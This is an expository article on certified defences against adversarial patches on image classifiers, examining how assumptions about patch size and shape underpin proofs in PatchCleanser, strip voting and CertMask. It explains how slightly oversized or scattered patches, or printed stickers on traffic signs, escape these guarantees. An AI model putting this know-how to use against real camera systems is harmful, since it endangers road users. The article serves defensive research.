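# Assumptions about patch size, shape and number in defences against adversarial patches

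## Patch attacks and the limits that defences assume

An adversarial patch is a region of an image, or of an object in front of a camera, that an attacker changes freely to cause a wrong prediction, leaving the rest of the image alone. The target is usually an image classifier, a neural network that takes an image and returns one label from a fixed list. Xiang, Sitawarin and colleagues surveyed defences for autonomous vehicles in *Certifiably Robust Perception Against Adversarial Patch Attacks* (2023). They describe stickers that made a model classify a stop sign as a speed limit sign, and others that hid the sign from an object detector.

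Most defences against adversarial patches depend on an assumption about the size, shape and number of patches, usually that there is one square patch covering at most a few percent of the image. This assumption is the patch limit, and a defence can claim to stop only attacks that stay within it.

### From faint noise to a printed sticker

Patch attacks grew out of an older kind of attack, in which the attacker changes every pixel of an image by a tiny amount so that the image looks the same to a person but the classifier's answer changes. A norm, usually written Lp, measures the size of the change, and a budget ε caps it. Under the L∞ norm, for example, no pixel value may change by more than ε. An attacker who has a copy of the model can find suitable noise by gradient descent, repeatedly computing how each pixel affects the score of the wrong label and adjusting all the pixels to raise that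 score.

Brown, Mané and colleagues (2017), in *Adversarial Patch*, dropped the requirement that the change be invisible. Many models run without a person checking each input, they argued, and a person who does see an odd sticker may take it for art. Their attack replaces part of the image outright. To make the patch, they took a random training image, pasted the patch in at a random place, size and angle, measured how probable the classifier found the target label, and adjusted the patch to raise that probability. Then they did it again with another image and another placement. In symbols, the finished patch is

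p̂ = arg max over p of E[ log Pr(ŷ | A(p, x, l, t)) ]

where A pastes the patch p into image x at location l after a transformation t (a rotation or a change of scale), ŷ is the label the attacker wants, and E averages over random images, locations and transformations. The averaging is what makes the patch portable. It cannot depend on any one background or viewing angle, so the attacker can prepare it without knowing the scene.

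The team used a standard colour printer to print a patch designed to make classifiers output the label "toaster", and laid it on a table near a banana. The classifier VGG16 had labelled the scene "banana" with 97% confidence, but with the patch in view it changed the label to "toaster" with 99% confidence. The team advised keeping the patch within 20 degrees of upright, and the patch worked on a third-party phone app only when it filled a significant fraction of the picture.

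A patch is easier to use in the physical world than faint noise over the whole image. *Certified Defenses for Adversarial Patches*, by Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2020), explains that a physical attacker works with stickers or paint on an object that fills only part of the frame. Noise over the whole image would require control of everything the camera sees. *Local Gradients Smoothing* (2018) gives a weaker reason, that whole-image noise loses its effect when the camera angle, rotation or lighting changes. This claim seems too strong, since Brown and colleagues cite earlier work in which printed images with such noise still fooled classifiers under different lighting and orientations.

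There is a sound physical argument for assuming that the attacker controls a limited area, but it does not justify assuming a particular size, a square shape or a single patch.

### Tests and proofs

An empirical defence is supported only by tests against particular attacks. These tests measure robust accuracy, the share of images that the model still classifies correctly under a given attack. A later attack may lower this figure, especially an adaptive attack, which the attacker designs with knowledge of the defence.

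Two early patch defences lost most of their robust accuracy against attacks that took the defence into account. *Local Gradients Smoothing* dims the image wherever pixel values change sharply, as they do inside adversarial patches. Digital watermarking, a 2018 method by Jamie Hayes, masks out dense areas where the classifier's loss is unusually sensitive to the pixels. Chiang and colleagues attacked both on ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs in 1,000 classes, with a patch of 42 × 42 pixels that the attacker could place only in the corners of the image. Against an attack that ignored the defence, smoothing kept 78% robust accuracy and watermarking 56%. When the attack accounted for the defence's processing step, the figures fell to 14% and 13%.

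A certified defence comes with a proof that, for certain images, no attack within the patch limit can change the model's correct answer. The proof covers attackers who know the model and the defence completely, as well as attacks not yet invented. Certified accuracy is the share of test images for which the proof holds. Measuring it requires labelled images, because the check compares the model's answers with the correct one.

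A model's true worst-case accuracy lies between its certified accuracy and its robust accuracy. Robust accuracy is an upper bound because any particular attack may miss a weakness, and certified accuracy is a lower bound because a proof may fail on an image that is in fact safe. Chiang and colleagues, who built the first certified defence against patches, reported both measures for CIFAR-10, a set of 32 × 32-pixel images in ten classes. With a patch of 5 × 5 pixels, their certified models had a robust accuracy of 29.1% under a gradient attack and a certified accuracy of 24.9%. On the same task, smoothing had a robust accuracy of 22.1% against the naive attack and 0.5% against the adaptive one.

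Both certified figures are low, and certification reduced the models' clean accuracy (accuracy on unattacked images) to only 33.9%. But the 24.9% cannot collapse as the 22.1% did, provided the attacker stays within the patch limit. The guarantee therefore depends on how that limit is defined.

### The threat model in symbols

A threat model is the statement of what the attacker is assumed able to do. For patches, the clearest version is in Xiang, Mahloujifar and Mittal (2021), in *PatchCleanser*, a certified defence that covers parts of the image with masks and compares the resulting predictions. Let x be an image of W × H pixels. A region r is a grid of the same size that holds 0 at each pixel the attacker may change and 1 everywhere else. The region set R collects all the regions that the attacker may choose from. The attacked images are then

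A_R(x) = { r ⊙ x + (1 − r) ⊙ z : r ∈ R, z any image }

where ⊙ means multiplication pixel by pixel. The first term keeps the original picture outside the region. The second fills the region with pixels from z, and since z can be any image at all, the filling is arbitrary. An attacked image therefore equals the original outside some region r in R and can be anything inside it.

A defended model D has a certificate for an image x with true label y if D(x′) = y for every x′ in A_R(x). R determines which images x′ the guarantee covers.

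This attacker is very strong in some respects. The region can lie anywhere, including on top of the main object, its pixels can take any valid values, and the attacker knows the model's parameters. The only other limit is that the region must belong to R. If R contains every 32 × 32 pixel square in a 224 × 224 image, it has 193 × 193 = 37,249 members, one for each position, and the proof must cover all of them. If the attacker uses a region that is not in R and does not fit inside a member of R, the proof does not apply, even if the attack is weak.

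R has to be restricted somehow, because if it contained the whole image, the attacker could replace a picture of a dog with a picture of a cat, and a classifier would be right to answer "cat". Chiang and colleagues make the reasonable demand that a patch should not change the answer if it is small enough and leaves most of the main object visible. How small it must be depends on the object and the picture, but a region set has to use one rule for all of them.

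### One square of known maximum size

Brown and colleagues masked their patch, one of the first, so that it could take any shape. The small square and the 2% figure appear in *LaVAN* (Karmon, Zoran and Goldberg, 2018), which used squares of 42 × 42 pixels in images of 299 × 299, about 2% of the pixels, and placed them to avoid the main object. Patches trained to work across many images, with pixel values kept within the range of a real picture, made the target label the classifier's first choice in 74.1% of attempts.

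That result shows how little area an attacker needs when working on the image file directly. Karmon and colleagues said that they were not trying to produce a physical attack, and noted that the printable patches of Brown and colleagues had to cover about 10% of the image, or about 35% when disguised, to work in about 90% of the tested conditions. The comparison is loose because Brown and colleagues wanted a patch that worked at any angle and scale, but it suggests that 2% is on the low side for a sticker that has to work when photographed.

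Certified defences focused on small square patches from the start. Unless they noted otherwise, Chiang and colleagues assumed a patch "restricted to a square of prescribed size". In *PatchGuard*, Xiang, Bhagoji and colleagues (2020) assumed more generally that all the altered pixels lie within one contiguous region and that the defender has a conservative estimate, an upper bound, of its size. They wrote that this matched the strongest threat model in earlier certified work, and their main experiments again used one square. A year later, the primary setting in the PatchCleanser paper was "one single square patch at any image location". The paper also tested other rectangles and pairs of patches, but its headline result, 62.1% certified accuracy on ImageNet, is for a square patch covering 2% of the pixels.

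Recent defences keep this convention. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, a defence that needs only one round of masking, model the patch as a solid rectangle of known dimensions and unknown location. They test squares of 1%, 2% and 3% of the image, which they describe as sizes common in earlier work, and leave unknown patch sizes to future work. *MRCert* (Zhou, Wei and colleagues, 2026) is the first masking-based defence that can certify its answer for an image that already carries an adversarial patch, a kind of certificate that Yatsura and colleagues proposed in 2023. It still assumes a contiguous square region, with one patch by default, and the reported results are for squares with sides of 16 and 32 pixels.

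Percentages of area make these squares sound smaller than they look. A 224 × 224 image has 50,176 pixels, so a "2% patch" covers about 1,004 of them. This is a square with about 32 pixels on each side, one seventh of the image's width.

| Image | Share of pixels | Side of the square |
|---|---|---|
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 1% | about 22 pixels |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 2% | about 32 pixels |
| 224 × 224 (ImageNet) | 3% | about 39 pixels |
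| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 0.4% | 2 pixels |
| 32 × 32 (CIFAR-10) | 2.4% | 5 pixels |

Most of the 17 certified defences that the survey by Xiang and colleagues covers certify against a single small patch. A capable attacker might place several, and a patch takes up more of the image as the vehicle gets closer. A 32-pixel sticker that covers 2% of the image covers about 8% once it looks twice as wide, because doubling the side multiplies the area by four. The survey lists this growth in apparent size among the open problems.

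### The reasons for the convention

In the PatchCleanser paper, Xiang and colleagues say they use a single square patch so that they can compare their results with those of earlier defences, which used the same setting. This is a good reason for having a benchmark, but it has no bearing on what attackers will do.

They also point out that defences against faint noise, or Lp attacks, need to know the norm and the size of the budget in advance, just as a patch defence needs to know the size of the patch. The comparison is logically sound, since every proof needs a bounded set of attacks to quantify over, but it is weaker as a justification for any particular bound. A noise budget can be tied at least roughly to human sight, because people start to notice the noise beyond some ε. Patch attackers don't try to go unnoticed, so nothing comparable ties them to 2%. Xiang and colleagues themselves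 list the dependence on prior knowledge of the patch as a limitation, and warn that underestimating its size or shape will undermine the robustness.

Another reason for focusing on a single patch, and in 2020 probably the most persuasive, was difficulty. The PatchGuard paper justified this focus by noting that nobody yet had a high-performance certified defence even for that case. Its best certified accuracy on ImageNet against a square patch covering 2% of the image was 26.0%. PatchCleanser raised the figure to 62.1%, and Lyu and colleagues report 75.5% for CertMask. The difficulty of defending against a single small square is therefore no longer a good reason to postpone work on other cases.

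### What fits inside the square

Assuming a single square patch is somewhat less restrictive than it sounds. Chiang and colleagues point out that an attacker who controls a square may choose to alter only some of its pixels. A proof of robustness to the square therefore also covers every patch, of any shape, that fits inside it.

If region s lies within region r, an attacker who controls r can leave the pixels outside s unchanged and so produce every image that an attacker confined to s could. If each region in a set S fits inside some region in R, then A_S(x) is a subset of A_R(x), and a certificate for R is also a certificate for S. Xiang and colleagues use the same rule for size in the PatchGuard paper, so robustness that they prove for a large patch also applies to a smaller one. The defender therefore needs only an upper bound on the patch, not its exact dimensions.

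If the proof assumes a 32-pixel square that can lie anywhere, it covers any patch whose full width and height are both at most 32 pixels. This includes a disc 32 pixels across, a 20 × 32 rectangle, and a star or a group of small stickers that fits within those limits. The patch's area does not matter. A horizontal strip 40 pixels long and 4 high has less than a sixth of the square's area and takes up about 0.3% of the image, but the certificate does not cover it because it is too long. An attack using the strip might still fail, but the proof does not guarantee that it will.

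The same holds for separated pieces. Two stickers of 5 × 5 pixels in opposite corners of a 224 × 224 image alter 50 pixels in total, about a thousandth of the image, but the smallest square that contains both is the whole image. In PatchGuard, Xiang and colleagues suggest treating several patches as one region large enough to hold them all, but they concede that this region can become too large for decent robustness when the patches are far apart.

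## How certified defences turn a patch limit into a proof

A certified defence must account for every possible position and content of the patch using a manageable number of classifier runs. Yang, Huang and colleagues (2023), in *Architecture-agnostic Iterative Black-box Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches*, sort the leading methods into two families. Pixel masking blanks out one part of the image after another, so that at least one mask covers the patch. Derandomised smoothing classifies many small pieces of the image and takes a vote, since the patch can touch only some of them. Yang and colleagues object that both families depend on knowing the patch's size, which masking uses to choose the masks and smoothing uses to calculate the certificate. Because the two proofs use the size at different points, an oversized patch invalidates them in different ways.

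### A set of masks that must hide the patch

PatchCleanser belongs to the masking family. It works with any image classifier F, because it changes only the images that F receives. A mask is a rectangle that blanks out the pixels beneath it. Xiang and colleagues require a covering mask set, which means that every region the attacker may use lies entirely inside at least one mask. If masks, like regions, hold 0 inside and 1 outside, a mask set M covers the region set R when

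for every r in R there is an m in M with m[i, j] ≤ r[i, j] at every pixel (i, j).

One small mask for each of the 37,249 positions of a 32-pixel square would satisfy this, but the classifier would have to run far too often. PatchCleanser uses fewer, larger masks and moves them across the image in steps. Take one axis at a time, with image side n, patch side v and a budget of q masks. The step between masks (the stride s) and the mask side w are then

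s = ⌈(n − v + 1) / q⌉ and w = v + s − 1,

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up. The patch has n − v + 1 possible positions along the axis, and each mask has to deal with its share of them. A mask that starts at pixel i hides a patch that starts anywhere from i to i + w − v, which is w − v + 1 positions. If this number is at least s, a patch that starts too late for one mask starts in time for the next, and no gap remains.

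For n = 224, v = 32 and q = 6, the patch has 193 possible positions along each axis, so the stride is 33 and the mask side is 32 + 33 − 1 = 64. Along each axis, the masks start at pixels 0, 33, 66, 99, 132 and 160, with the last shifted back to end at the image edge. Combining the six positions on each axis gives 36 masks. Each mask covers about 8% of the image to hide a patch that covers 2%.

### Two rounds of masking

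At least one of the 36 masked images no longer contains any of the patch, and the classifier will probably label that one correctly. But the defender does not know which one it is, and the attacker can influence most of the others, so a simple majority vote would usually favour the attacker. PatchCleanser settles the matter with a second round of masks:

1. Apply each mask on its own and classify the 36 results. If all the labels agree, return that label (case I).
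2. Otherwise, find the majority label. Take each mask that led to a different label, add every mask in the set on top of it in turn, and classify again. If all 36 of these labels agree, return that label (case II).
3. If no mask passes this test, return the majority label from the first round (case III).

The certificate depends on a condition called two-mask correctness. For a clean image x with true label y, the classifier must be right under every pair of masks:

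F(x ⊙ m₀ ⊙ m₁) = y for all m₀ and m₁ in M.

The two masks may be the same, so the condition also covers images with only one mask applied. With 36 masks, there are 630 pairs of different masks and 36 single masks, so there are 666 images to check. If the mask set covers R and all 666 predictions are correct, then by the theorem PatchCleanser returns y for every attacked image in A_R(x).

To prove it, suppose that the attacker has altered x inside some region r in R, and call the result x′. Because the mask set covers R, some mask m* hides the whole of r, and therefore

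x′ ⊙ m* = x ⊙ m*.

The proof uses the patch limit in this line. It reduces an image the defender has never seen to one the check has already covered, and the three cases follow from this line.

In case I, all the first-round labels agree. One of them comes from applying m*, which produces a masked clean image that the classifier labels y, so the shared label is y.

For case II, suppose some mask m led to a wrong label. The second round adds m* on top of m, which removes the patch, so the classifier labels x ⊙ m ⊙ m* as y. The second-round labels for m therefore cannot all match the wrong label, and the defence rejects m.

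Case III could fail only if the majority label were wrong. But then m*, which gives the label y, would be one of the dissenting masks. Adding any second mask to m* produces the clean image under two masks, which the classifier labels y. Step 2 would therefore have accepted y, and the defence would not have reached step 3.

Because the check uses only clean images, 666 predictions can account for unlimited attacks. The check does not apply to a patch that no single mask can hide, so the certification procedure of Xiang and colleagues first tests whether the masks cover the region set. If they do not, it certifies no images.

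### A 40-pixel patch under 64-pixel masks

Suppose the defender has prepared these 36 masks for a 32-pixel square, but the attacker uses a 40-pixel square. The larger patch has 185 possible positions along each axis. A 64-pixel mask fully covers it at 64 − 40 + 1 = 25 of them, and since these ranges do not overlap, the six masks along each axis cover it at 150 positions. No mask fully covers the patch at the other 35 positions, where it starts at pixels 25 to 32, 58 to 65, 91 to 98, 124 to 131, or 157 to 159.

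A mask hides the whole patch only if the position is favourable on both axes, which is true of (150/185)², or about 66%, of placements. The proof still works at those placements, because m* exists. But the attacker can choose one of the other 34%, so this partial guarantee would be useful only if stickers landed at random.

Suppose the patch starts at pixel 28 in both directions. The best single mask, the one in the corner, hides 36 × 36 of the patch's pixels and leaves an L-shaped border of 304 visible, so every first-round image contains some of the patch. If the attacker can get the same wrong label for all 36 images, PatchCleanser returns that label under case I without starting the second round. The proof doesn't establish whether an attacker could do this with so narrow a border, which would have to be tested by experiment.

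The guarantee fails well before 40 pixels. No mask fully covers a 33-pixel square that starts at pixel 32, 65, 98 or 131 on either axis. The masks still hide the square at about 96% of placements, but certified accuracy against 33-pixel squares is zero. One extra pixel can hardly have changed the actual danger that much. Salman, Jain and colleagues (2021), in *Certified Patch Robustness via Smoothed Vision Transformers*, found the same sudden drop in the older PatchGuard defence, whose published results at different patch sizes come from separate models, each with 0% certified accuracy against any larger patch. A PatchCleanser user who expects 40-pixel patches can recalculate the masks, which gives a stride of 31 and a mask side of 70, with some loss of accuracy.

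### What two masks cost the classifier

Two 64-pixel masks can hide up to 16% of an image, and the classifier has to recognise the object under all 666 combinations of mask positions. Certified accuracy therefore depends on how well the classifier recognises partly hidden objects. On ImageNet, PatchCleanser with a vision transformer has a clean accuracy of 83.9%, less than a percentage point below the undefended model, but its certified accuracy against a square patch covering 2% of the image is 62.1%. With a ResNet, an older type of network, certified accuracy is 53.0%.

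In *Certified Defense against Adversarial Patches on Traffic Signs via Mask-Aware Training*, Saxena, Verma and colleagues (2026) applied PatchCleanser to a German benchmark with 43 kinds of traffic sign. Their patch covered 2.4% of the image, and the formula gave 36 masks of 38 × 38 pixels on images of 128 × 128. A normally trained ResNet-50 kept a clean accuracy of 96.1% inside the defence, but only 4.8% of the images could be certified, because a sign's meaning often depends on a small symbol at its centre, which one mask can hide. In a smaller network, each of the four central masks raised the error rate to between 50% and 59%. Signs for 30, 50 and 80 look the same without their digits, and none of the 651 speed-limit images passed the check.

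Saxena and colleagues then trained the classifier on images with random pairs of the defence's masks over them, favouring masks near the centre. Certified accuracy rose from 4.8% to 60.0%, and clean accuracy with the defence fell to 93.7%. The proof still holds because it doesn't depend on how F was trained. But the training masks are the size the formula gives for a 20-pixel patch, so the classifier now depends on the patch limit, as does the defence around it. The results come from 2,000 test images and a single training run for each setting.

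Saha, Yu and colleagues (2023) had earlier improved PatchCleanser on ordinary photographs. They replaced the random squares blanked out in its original training with the masks that most increased the classifier's error. In a comparison by Lyu and colleagues, this version reached 64.9% certified accuracy on ImageNet against a patch covering 2% of the image, about three points more than the original.

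*PatchDEMUX* (2025) extends the covering step to classifiers that list several objects in one image, and *CertVLA* (2026) extends it to models that turn camera images and written instructions into robot actions. Both need a mask that hides the entire patch, so both make the same assumption about its size.

### Votes that a patch can reach

In *(De)Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Defense against Patch Attacks*, Levine and Feizi (2020) show the classifier one vertical strip of the image at a time. The strip is b pixels wide, and a special blank value replaces everything outside it. The classifier labels one strip starting at each column, so an image 224 pixels wide gives 224 strips. A strip that runs past the right edge continues at the left. Let n_c(x) be the number of strips of image x labelled c. The defence returns the class with the largest n_c(x).

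Earlier smoothing methods classified a random sample of altered images, so their certificates held only with high probability. With only 224 strips, the defence can count every vote, so its certificate is exact. The method is called derandomised because it doesn't sample.

The proof asks how many votes the patch can affect. Suppose that it occupies columns i to i + v − 1. A strip that starts at column x touches it if x lies anywhere from i − b + 1 to i + v − 1. There are

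Δ = v + b − 1

such strips. This is where the patch limit enters. Only the patch's width matters, because each strip runs the full height of the image.

All the other strips contain nothing but original pixels, so their votes stay the same. In the worst case the attacker controls all Δ remaining votes, takes them away from the leading class c and gives them to a rival c′. The leader loses Δ votes and the rival gains Δ, so the lead shrinks by as much as 2Δ. The answer is safe if

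n_c(x) > n_c′(x) + 2Δ for every other class c′.

If the attack can at most force a tie, the result depends on how ties are broken. Levine and Feizi break ties in favour of the lower-numbered class, so a lead of exactly 2Δ is enough when c is that class.

With strips 19 pixels wide and a 32-pixel patch, Δ is 50 and the leading class needs a lead of 100 votes, or slightly more if it would lose a tie. If only two classes receive votes and every strip votes once, it must win by at least 162 votes to 62. Almost three quarters of the strips must therefore vote for the correct class, although each contains only about a twelfth of the picture.

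These defences rely heavily on the assumption of a single compact patch. Levine and Feizi illustrate this with an 8 × 8 image, a 3 × 3 patch and a classifier that sees only four pixels. If those four pixels are chosen at random, the chance that at least one lies in the patch is about 46%. If they form a 2 × 2 block, the chance is 25%. Compact pieces also give the classifier more to recognise. An attacker who could scatter the same nine pixels around the image would remove the block's advantage in overlapping the patch less often.

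### A limit that comes after the vote

PatchCleanser needs the patch size before it can process an image. In strip voting, the size plays no part in choosing the label and enters only when someone calculates the certificate. The defender can therefore turn the inequality round and ask how large a patch each image can withstand:

v ≤ (lead / 2) − b + 1,

again leaving aside ties. With 19-pixel strips, an image with a lead of 150 votes has a certificate for patches up to 57 pixels wide, while a lead of 60 votes is enough only for 12 pixels. As the assumed patch grows, images lose their certificates one by one, so certified accuracy falls gradually where a fixed mask set would take it straight to zero. On CIFAR-10, Levine and Feizi found that the best strip width did not seem to depend on the patch size, which suggests that one trained model can serve for many sizes.

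This flexibility is limited because no lead can exceed the number of strips. For a patch 95 pixels on each side, which covers about 18% of the image, Δ is 113 and the required lead is 226, more than the 224 votes available. At 94 pixels the required lead is exactly 224, so a certificate is possible only if the vote is unanimous and the rule for ties favours the winner. Yang and colleagues derive a higher general bound of half the image's width, or a quarter of its area, because they leave out the strip width when they simplify the formula.

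A defence can certify against larger patches if it gives a weaker guarantee. *Scalable and Precise Patch Robustness Certification for Deep Learning Models* (2025) certifies that the correct label stays among the classifier's k highest-ranked labels. For one ImageNet photograph, it could guarantee that the correct label ranked first against a 16-pixel patch and in the top 11 of 1,000 against an 80-pixel patch.

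Early results for strip voting were modest on large images. Levine and Feizi certified 57.6% of CIFAR-10 images against a 5 × 5 patch, but only 13.9% of ImageNet images against a 42 × 42 patch, with a clean accuracy of 44.6% on ImageNet. The proof was sound, but the classifiers were poor at recognising objects from narrow strips. Salman and colleagues kept the proof and switched to vision transformers, which divide an image into small tiles and can skip the blank ones. With 19-pixel strips and a 32-pixel patch, certified accuracy rose from 18.3% with a ResNet-50 to 38.3% with their largest transformer, and clean accuracy rose from 51.5% to 69.3%.

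With strips 37 pixels wide at test time, clean accuracy rose to 73.2%, while certified accuracy against 32-pixel patches barely changed, at 38.2%. Wider strips show the classifier more of the image, but the patch touches more of them. Δ rises from 50 to 68 and the required lead from 100 votes to 136, and at this patch size the two effects almost cancel out. The ceiling on certifiable patch size also drops, from 94 pixels to 76, so widening the strips to improve clean accuracy rules out certificates against the largest patches.

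### CertMask's single round

Lyu and colleagues designed CertMask to need only one round of masking. They place its smaller masks so densely that k of them each hide any allowed patch, then use k to identify the right label. If all the predictions agree, CertMask returns the shared label. If they disagree and one label occurs exactly k times, it returns that label, on the reasoning that those predictions must come from the k images whose masks hide the patch. Otherwise it returns the majority label.

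The main experiments use k = 6, with three masks overlapping horizontally and two vertically. For a 32-pixel patch, each mask is 48 pixels on a side. A mask hides the patch if the patch's centre falls within a central zone whose width is the mask width minus the patch width, here 48 − 32 = 16 pixels. The masks are therefore placed every 16/3 pixels horizontally and every 8 pixels vertically, so that three zones overlap horizontally and two vertically.

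Lyu and colleagues report that CertMask has a clean accuracy of 84.5% on ImageNet, in addition to the 75.5% certified accuracy mentioned earlier. As they stress, its number of classifier runs grows in proportion to the number of masks, whereas PatchCleanser's worst case grows with the square of that number. But CertMask needs many more masks. For these settings, the paper's formula gives 42 × 28 = 1,176 masks, whereas PatchCleanser with 36 masks has at most 666 distinct images to classify.

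Fewer masks hide a patch that exceeds the size limit. For a 40-pixel patch, the zone shrinks from 16 pixels to 8, so only one or two masks hide it. If the attacker changes all the other predictions to the same wrong label, the correct label occurs only once or twice and no label occurs six times, so CertMask returns the majority label, which is the attacker's. No mask can hide a patch larger than 48 pixels.

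A patch that is too small can also make it fail. This is more serious, because a 24-pixel patch fits inside a 32-pixel square and is therefore within the limit. At 24 pixels the zone widens to 24, and 12 or 15 masks hide the patch. The correct label then occurs at least 12 times, and again there may be no label that occurs exactly six times, so the majority decides. Even an attacker who uses the full 32 pixels could cause the same failure by leaving one extra prediction correct, which would give the correct label seven votes.

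The paper's four theorems concern how many masks are needed and how many of them hide a patch. They prove that at least k masks hide the patch, but not that the rule for choosing the label returns the right one.

A cleverer rule would not fix this if the certificate still checked only one mask at a time. Suppose two clean pictures are identical except for a small mark in each of two opposite corners. Both marks mean "cat" in the first picture and "dog" in the second. A single mask can hide only one mark, so a classifier can label both pictures correctly under every single mask. If an attacker replaces one "cat" mark in the first picture with a "dog" mark, the result is the same image as the second picture with the "dog" mark in the opposite corner replaced by a "cat" mark. No defence can label the same image both "cat" and "dog", so a valid certificate cannot cover both pictures.

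Two-mask correctness rules this out. Two masks can hide both marks, which leaves the two pictures identical. The classifier cannot label the same image both "cat" and "dog", so at least one picture fails the check. PatchCleanser's certificate therefore needs the second mask. Xiang and colleagues do describe a variant whose number of classifier runs grows only in proportion to the number of masks, with the same guarantee but lower clean accuracy.

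CertMask's 75.5% seems best read as how often the classifier withstands each mask applied alone, an easier test than withstanding every pair of masks. That figure does not yet have the kind of proof that supports PatchCleanser's 62.1%.

### Certified accuracy in 2025 and 2026

In 2026, Zhou and colleagues, who developed MRCert, compared recent defences from both families on ImageNet, using the same underlying vision transformer. For masking they tested PatchCURE, a faster successor to PatchCleanser from 2024, and for voting they tested VOT, also from 2024. MRCert requires correct answers under every combination of three masks, a stricter test than PatchCleanser's, because it is meant to certify images that may already carry a patch. The table shows their figures beside the earlier ones, all for a 32-pixel square patch in a 224 × 224 image.

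| Defence | Method | Clean accuracy | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Strip voting with a ResNet-50 (2021) | voting | 51.5% | 18.3% |
| Strip voting with a vision transformer (2021) | voting | 69.3% | 38.3% |
| VOT (2024) | voting | 71.4% | 41.2% |
| PatchCleanser (2021) | two masks | 83.9% | 62.1% |
| PatchCleanser with worst-case mask training (2023) | two masks | 82.4% | 64.9% |
| PatchCURE (2024) | two masks | 81.4% | 53.4% |
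| MRCert (2026) | three masks | 81.3% | 39.5% |
| CertMask (2025) | one mask, label rule unproved | 84.5% | 75.5% |

Masking performed better at this size. PatchCURE's certified accuracy was about 12 percentage points higher than VOT's, and its clean accuracy was 10 points higher. At 16 pixels the gap in certified accuracy was similar, with 63.5% for PatchCURE and 50.9% for VOT. VOT's clean accuracy was 71.4% at both sizes, as expected, because it uses the patch size only to calculate the certificate. PatchCURE needed larger masks for the larger patch, but this lowered its clean accuracy by only 0.2 points.

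## Choosing the assumed patch size

Most of the results so far are for a patch 32 pixels wide in an image of 224 × 224 pixels. Researchers share this size because it makes their defences easy to compare. Someone protecting a real camera instead has to choose a limit high enough for the certificate to cover the patches that attackers use, but if the limit is too high, few images qualify for a certificate.

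### From centimetres to pixels

Attackers make stickers of a certain width in centimetres, whereas defences count pixels. To convert one into the other, suppose that a camera system cuts each traffic sign out of the frame and gives the classifier a square crop, which a sign 75 cm wide exactly fills. A square sticker w centimetres wide then covers

(w / 75)²

of the image. The usual 2% corresponds to a sticker about 10.6 cm wide, not much larger than a drinks coaster. A 20 cm sticker covers about 7%, or a square of 60 pixels. A sheet of A4 paper is 29.7 cm long, and the smallest square that contains it covers 16%. An attacker with an office printer can therefore exceed the usual limit several times over on a single sheet.

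The sticker's share of the image depends on how tightly the image is cropped around the sign. If the sign takes up only 80% of the crop's width, the 20 cm sticker covers 4.6% of the image. Distance does not affect this share, because the crop shrinks along with the sign.

Without cropping, halving the distance quadruples the sticker's share of the frame. A square frame with a 60-degree field of view captures a scene about 11.5 m wide at a distance of 10 m. The 20 cm sticker covers about 0.03% of this frame at 10 m, 0.12% at 5 m and 0.48% at 2.5 m. These shares are all well below a 2% limit, but at 10 m the entire sign covers only about 0.4% of the frame, so a 2% patch would hide it completely and no classifier could be expected to read it. For objects like signs, it makes more sense to set the limit relative to the object, although the system then needs another model to find the sign, and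 attackers can target that model too.

### How large a patch an attack needs

A defender can also test how large a patch has to be to work. McCoyd, Park and colleagues (2020), in *Minority Reports Defense*, did this for two sets of 28 × 28-pixel images, the handwritten digits of MNIST and the clothing pictures of Fashion MNIST. For each image, they picked a target label that the undefended classifier rated very unlikely, then tried to produce it by placing a single patch in each possible position in turn. On MNIST, the attack succeeded for 19% of images with a 4 × 4 patch, 45% with a 6 × 6 patch and 80% with an 8 × 8 patch. On Fashion MNIST, it succeeded for 50% with a 5 × 5 patch.

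A test like this shows roughly the size at which patches become dangerous, so the assumed limit should be at least that large. It cannot give the upper bound that a certificate needs, because attack success kept rising with size and an attacker therefore has good reason to use the largest patch that will fit. McCoyd and colleagues chose 5 × 5 for all their datasets because recent work had used that size.

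### What caution costs

Xiang and colleagues measured how PatchCleanser's certified accuracy falls as the assumed patch grows, keeping the number of masks at 36. The table lists their results for a vision transformer on ImageNet, along with the size of the equivalent sticker on a 75 cm sign. It also gives the share of the image that two masks can hide at once, calculated from the mask-size formula. The accuracies are for ordinary photographs, so they do not predict results on signs.

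| Assumed patch | Share of image | Sticker on a 75 cm sign | Most that two masks hide | Certified accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| about 22 pixels | 1% | 7.5 cm | 12% | 66.4% |
| 32 pixels | 2% | 10.6 cm | 16% | 62.1% |
| about 39 pixels | 3% | 13.0 cm | 19% | 59.0% |
| 64 pixels | 8% | 21.4 cm | 32% | 46.1% |
| 112 pixels | 25% | 37.5 cm | 65% | 20.5% |

Doubling the assumed patch width from 32 to 64 pixels lowers certified accuracy by 16 percentage points. At 112 pixels, half the width of the image, the classifier correctly labels about a fifth of the photographs under every pair of masks, even though some pairs hide nearly two thirds of the picture. This is a respectable result, since Xiang and colleagues found that strip voting and another older defence certify no images once the patch is 96 pixels wide.

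They also tested what happens when the defender overestimates the patch size. The real patch was 32 pixels wide, and the assumed area ranged up to four times the real one. Clean accuracy hardly changed, while certified accuracy fell gradually. The two-mask check uses only the clean image and the masks, so its result doesn't depend on the patch's real size. A defender who assumes a 64-pixel patch gets the 64-pixel result, 46.1%, even if every attacker uses 32 pixels. The table therefore shows the exact loss of accuracy from overestimating. The certificate is void if the defender underestimates the patch by even one pixel.

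Whether to assume a larger patch depends on how likely one is. Suppose the defender thinks the patch is at most 32 pixels wide with probability p, and otherwise at most 64. Assuming 32 pixels gives a guarantee that covers 62.1% of images but holds only with probability p, while assuming 64 gives one that covers 46.1% in either case. The larger limit is better on average if p is below 46.1 / 62.1, or about 74%. But attackers don't choose sizes at random, and one who knows the limit will exceed it if possible, so p is better read as the defender's confidence that a physical constraint, such as the space on the object, rules out a larger patch.

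Clean accuracy barely reflects the loss of certificates as the assumed patch grows. It was still above 80% for a 112-pixel patch and fell to 0.1%, the level of random guessing, only at 192 pixels. This is because PatchCleanser can label a clean image correctly even if some masks mislead the classifier, as long as the majority label is right and no wrong label passes the second round, whereas a certificate requires all 666 predictions to be correct. Someone who monitors only everyday performance could change the assumed patch size considerably and notice little difference.

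Using fewer masks also lowers certified accuracy. With 4 masks instead of 36, PatchCleanser took 79 milliseconds per image, down from 672, but its certified accuracy against a 2% patch dropped to 44.3%. This is slightly lower than its certified accuracy when it allows a patch twice as wide and keeps all 36 masks.

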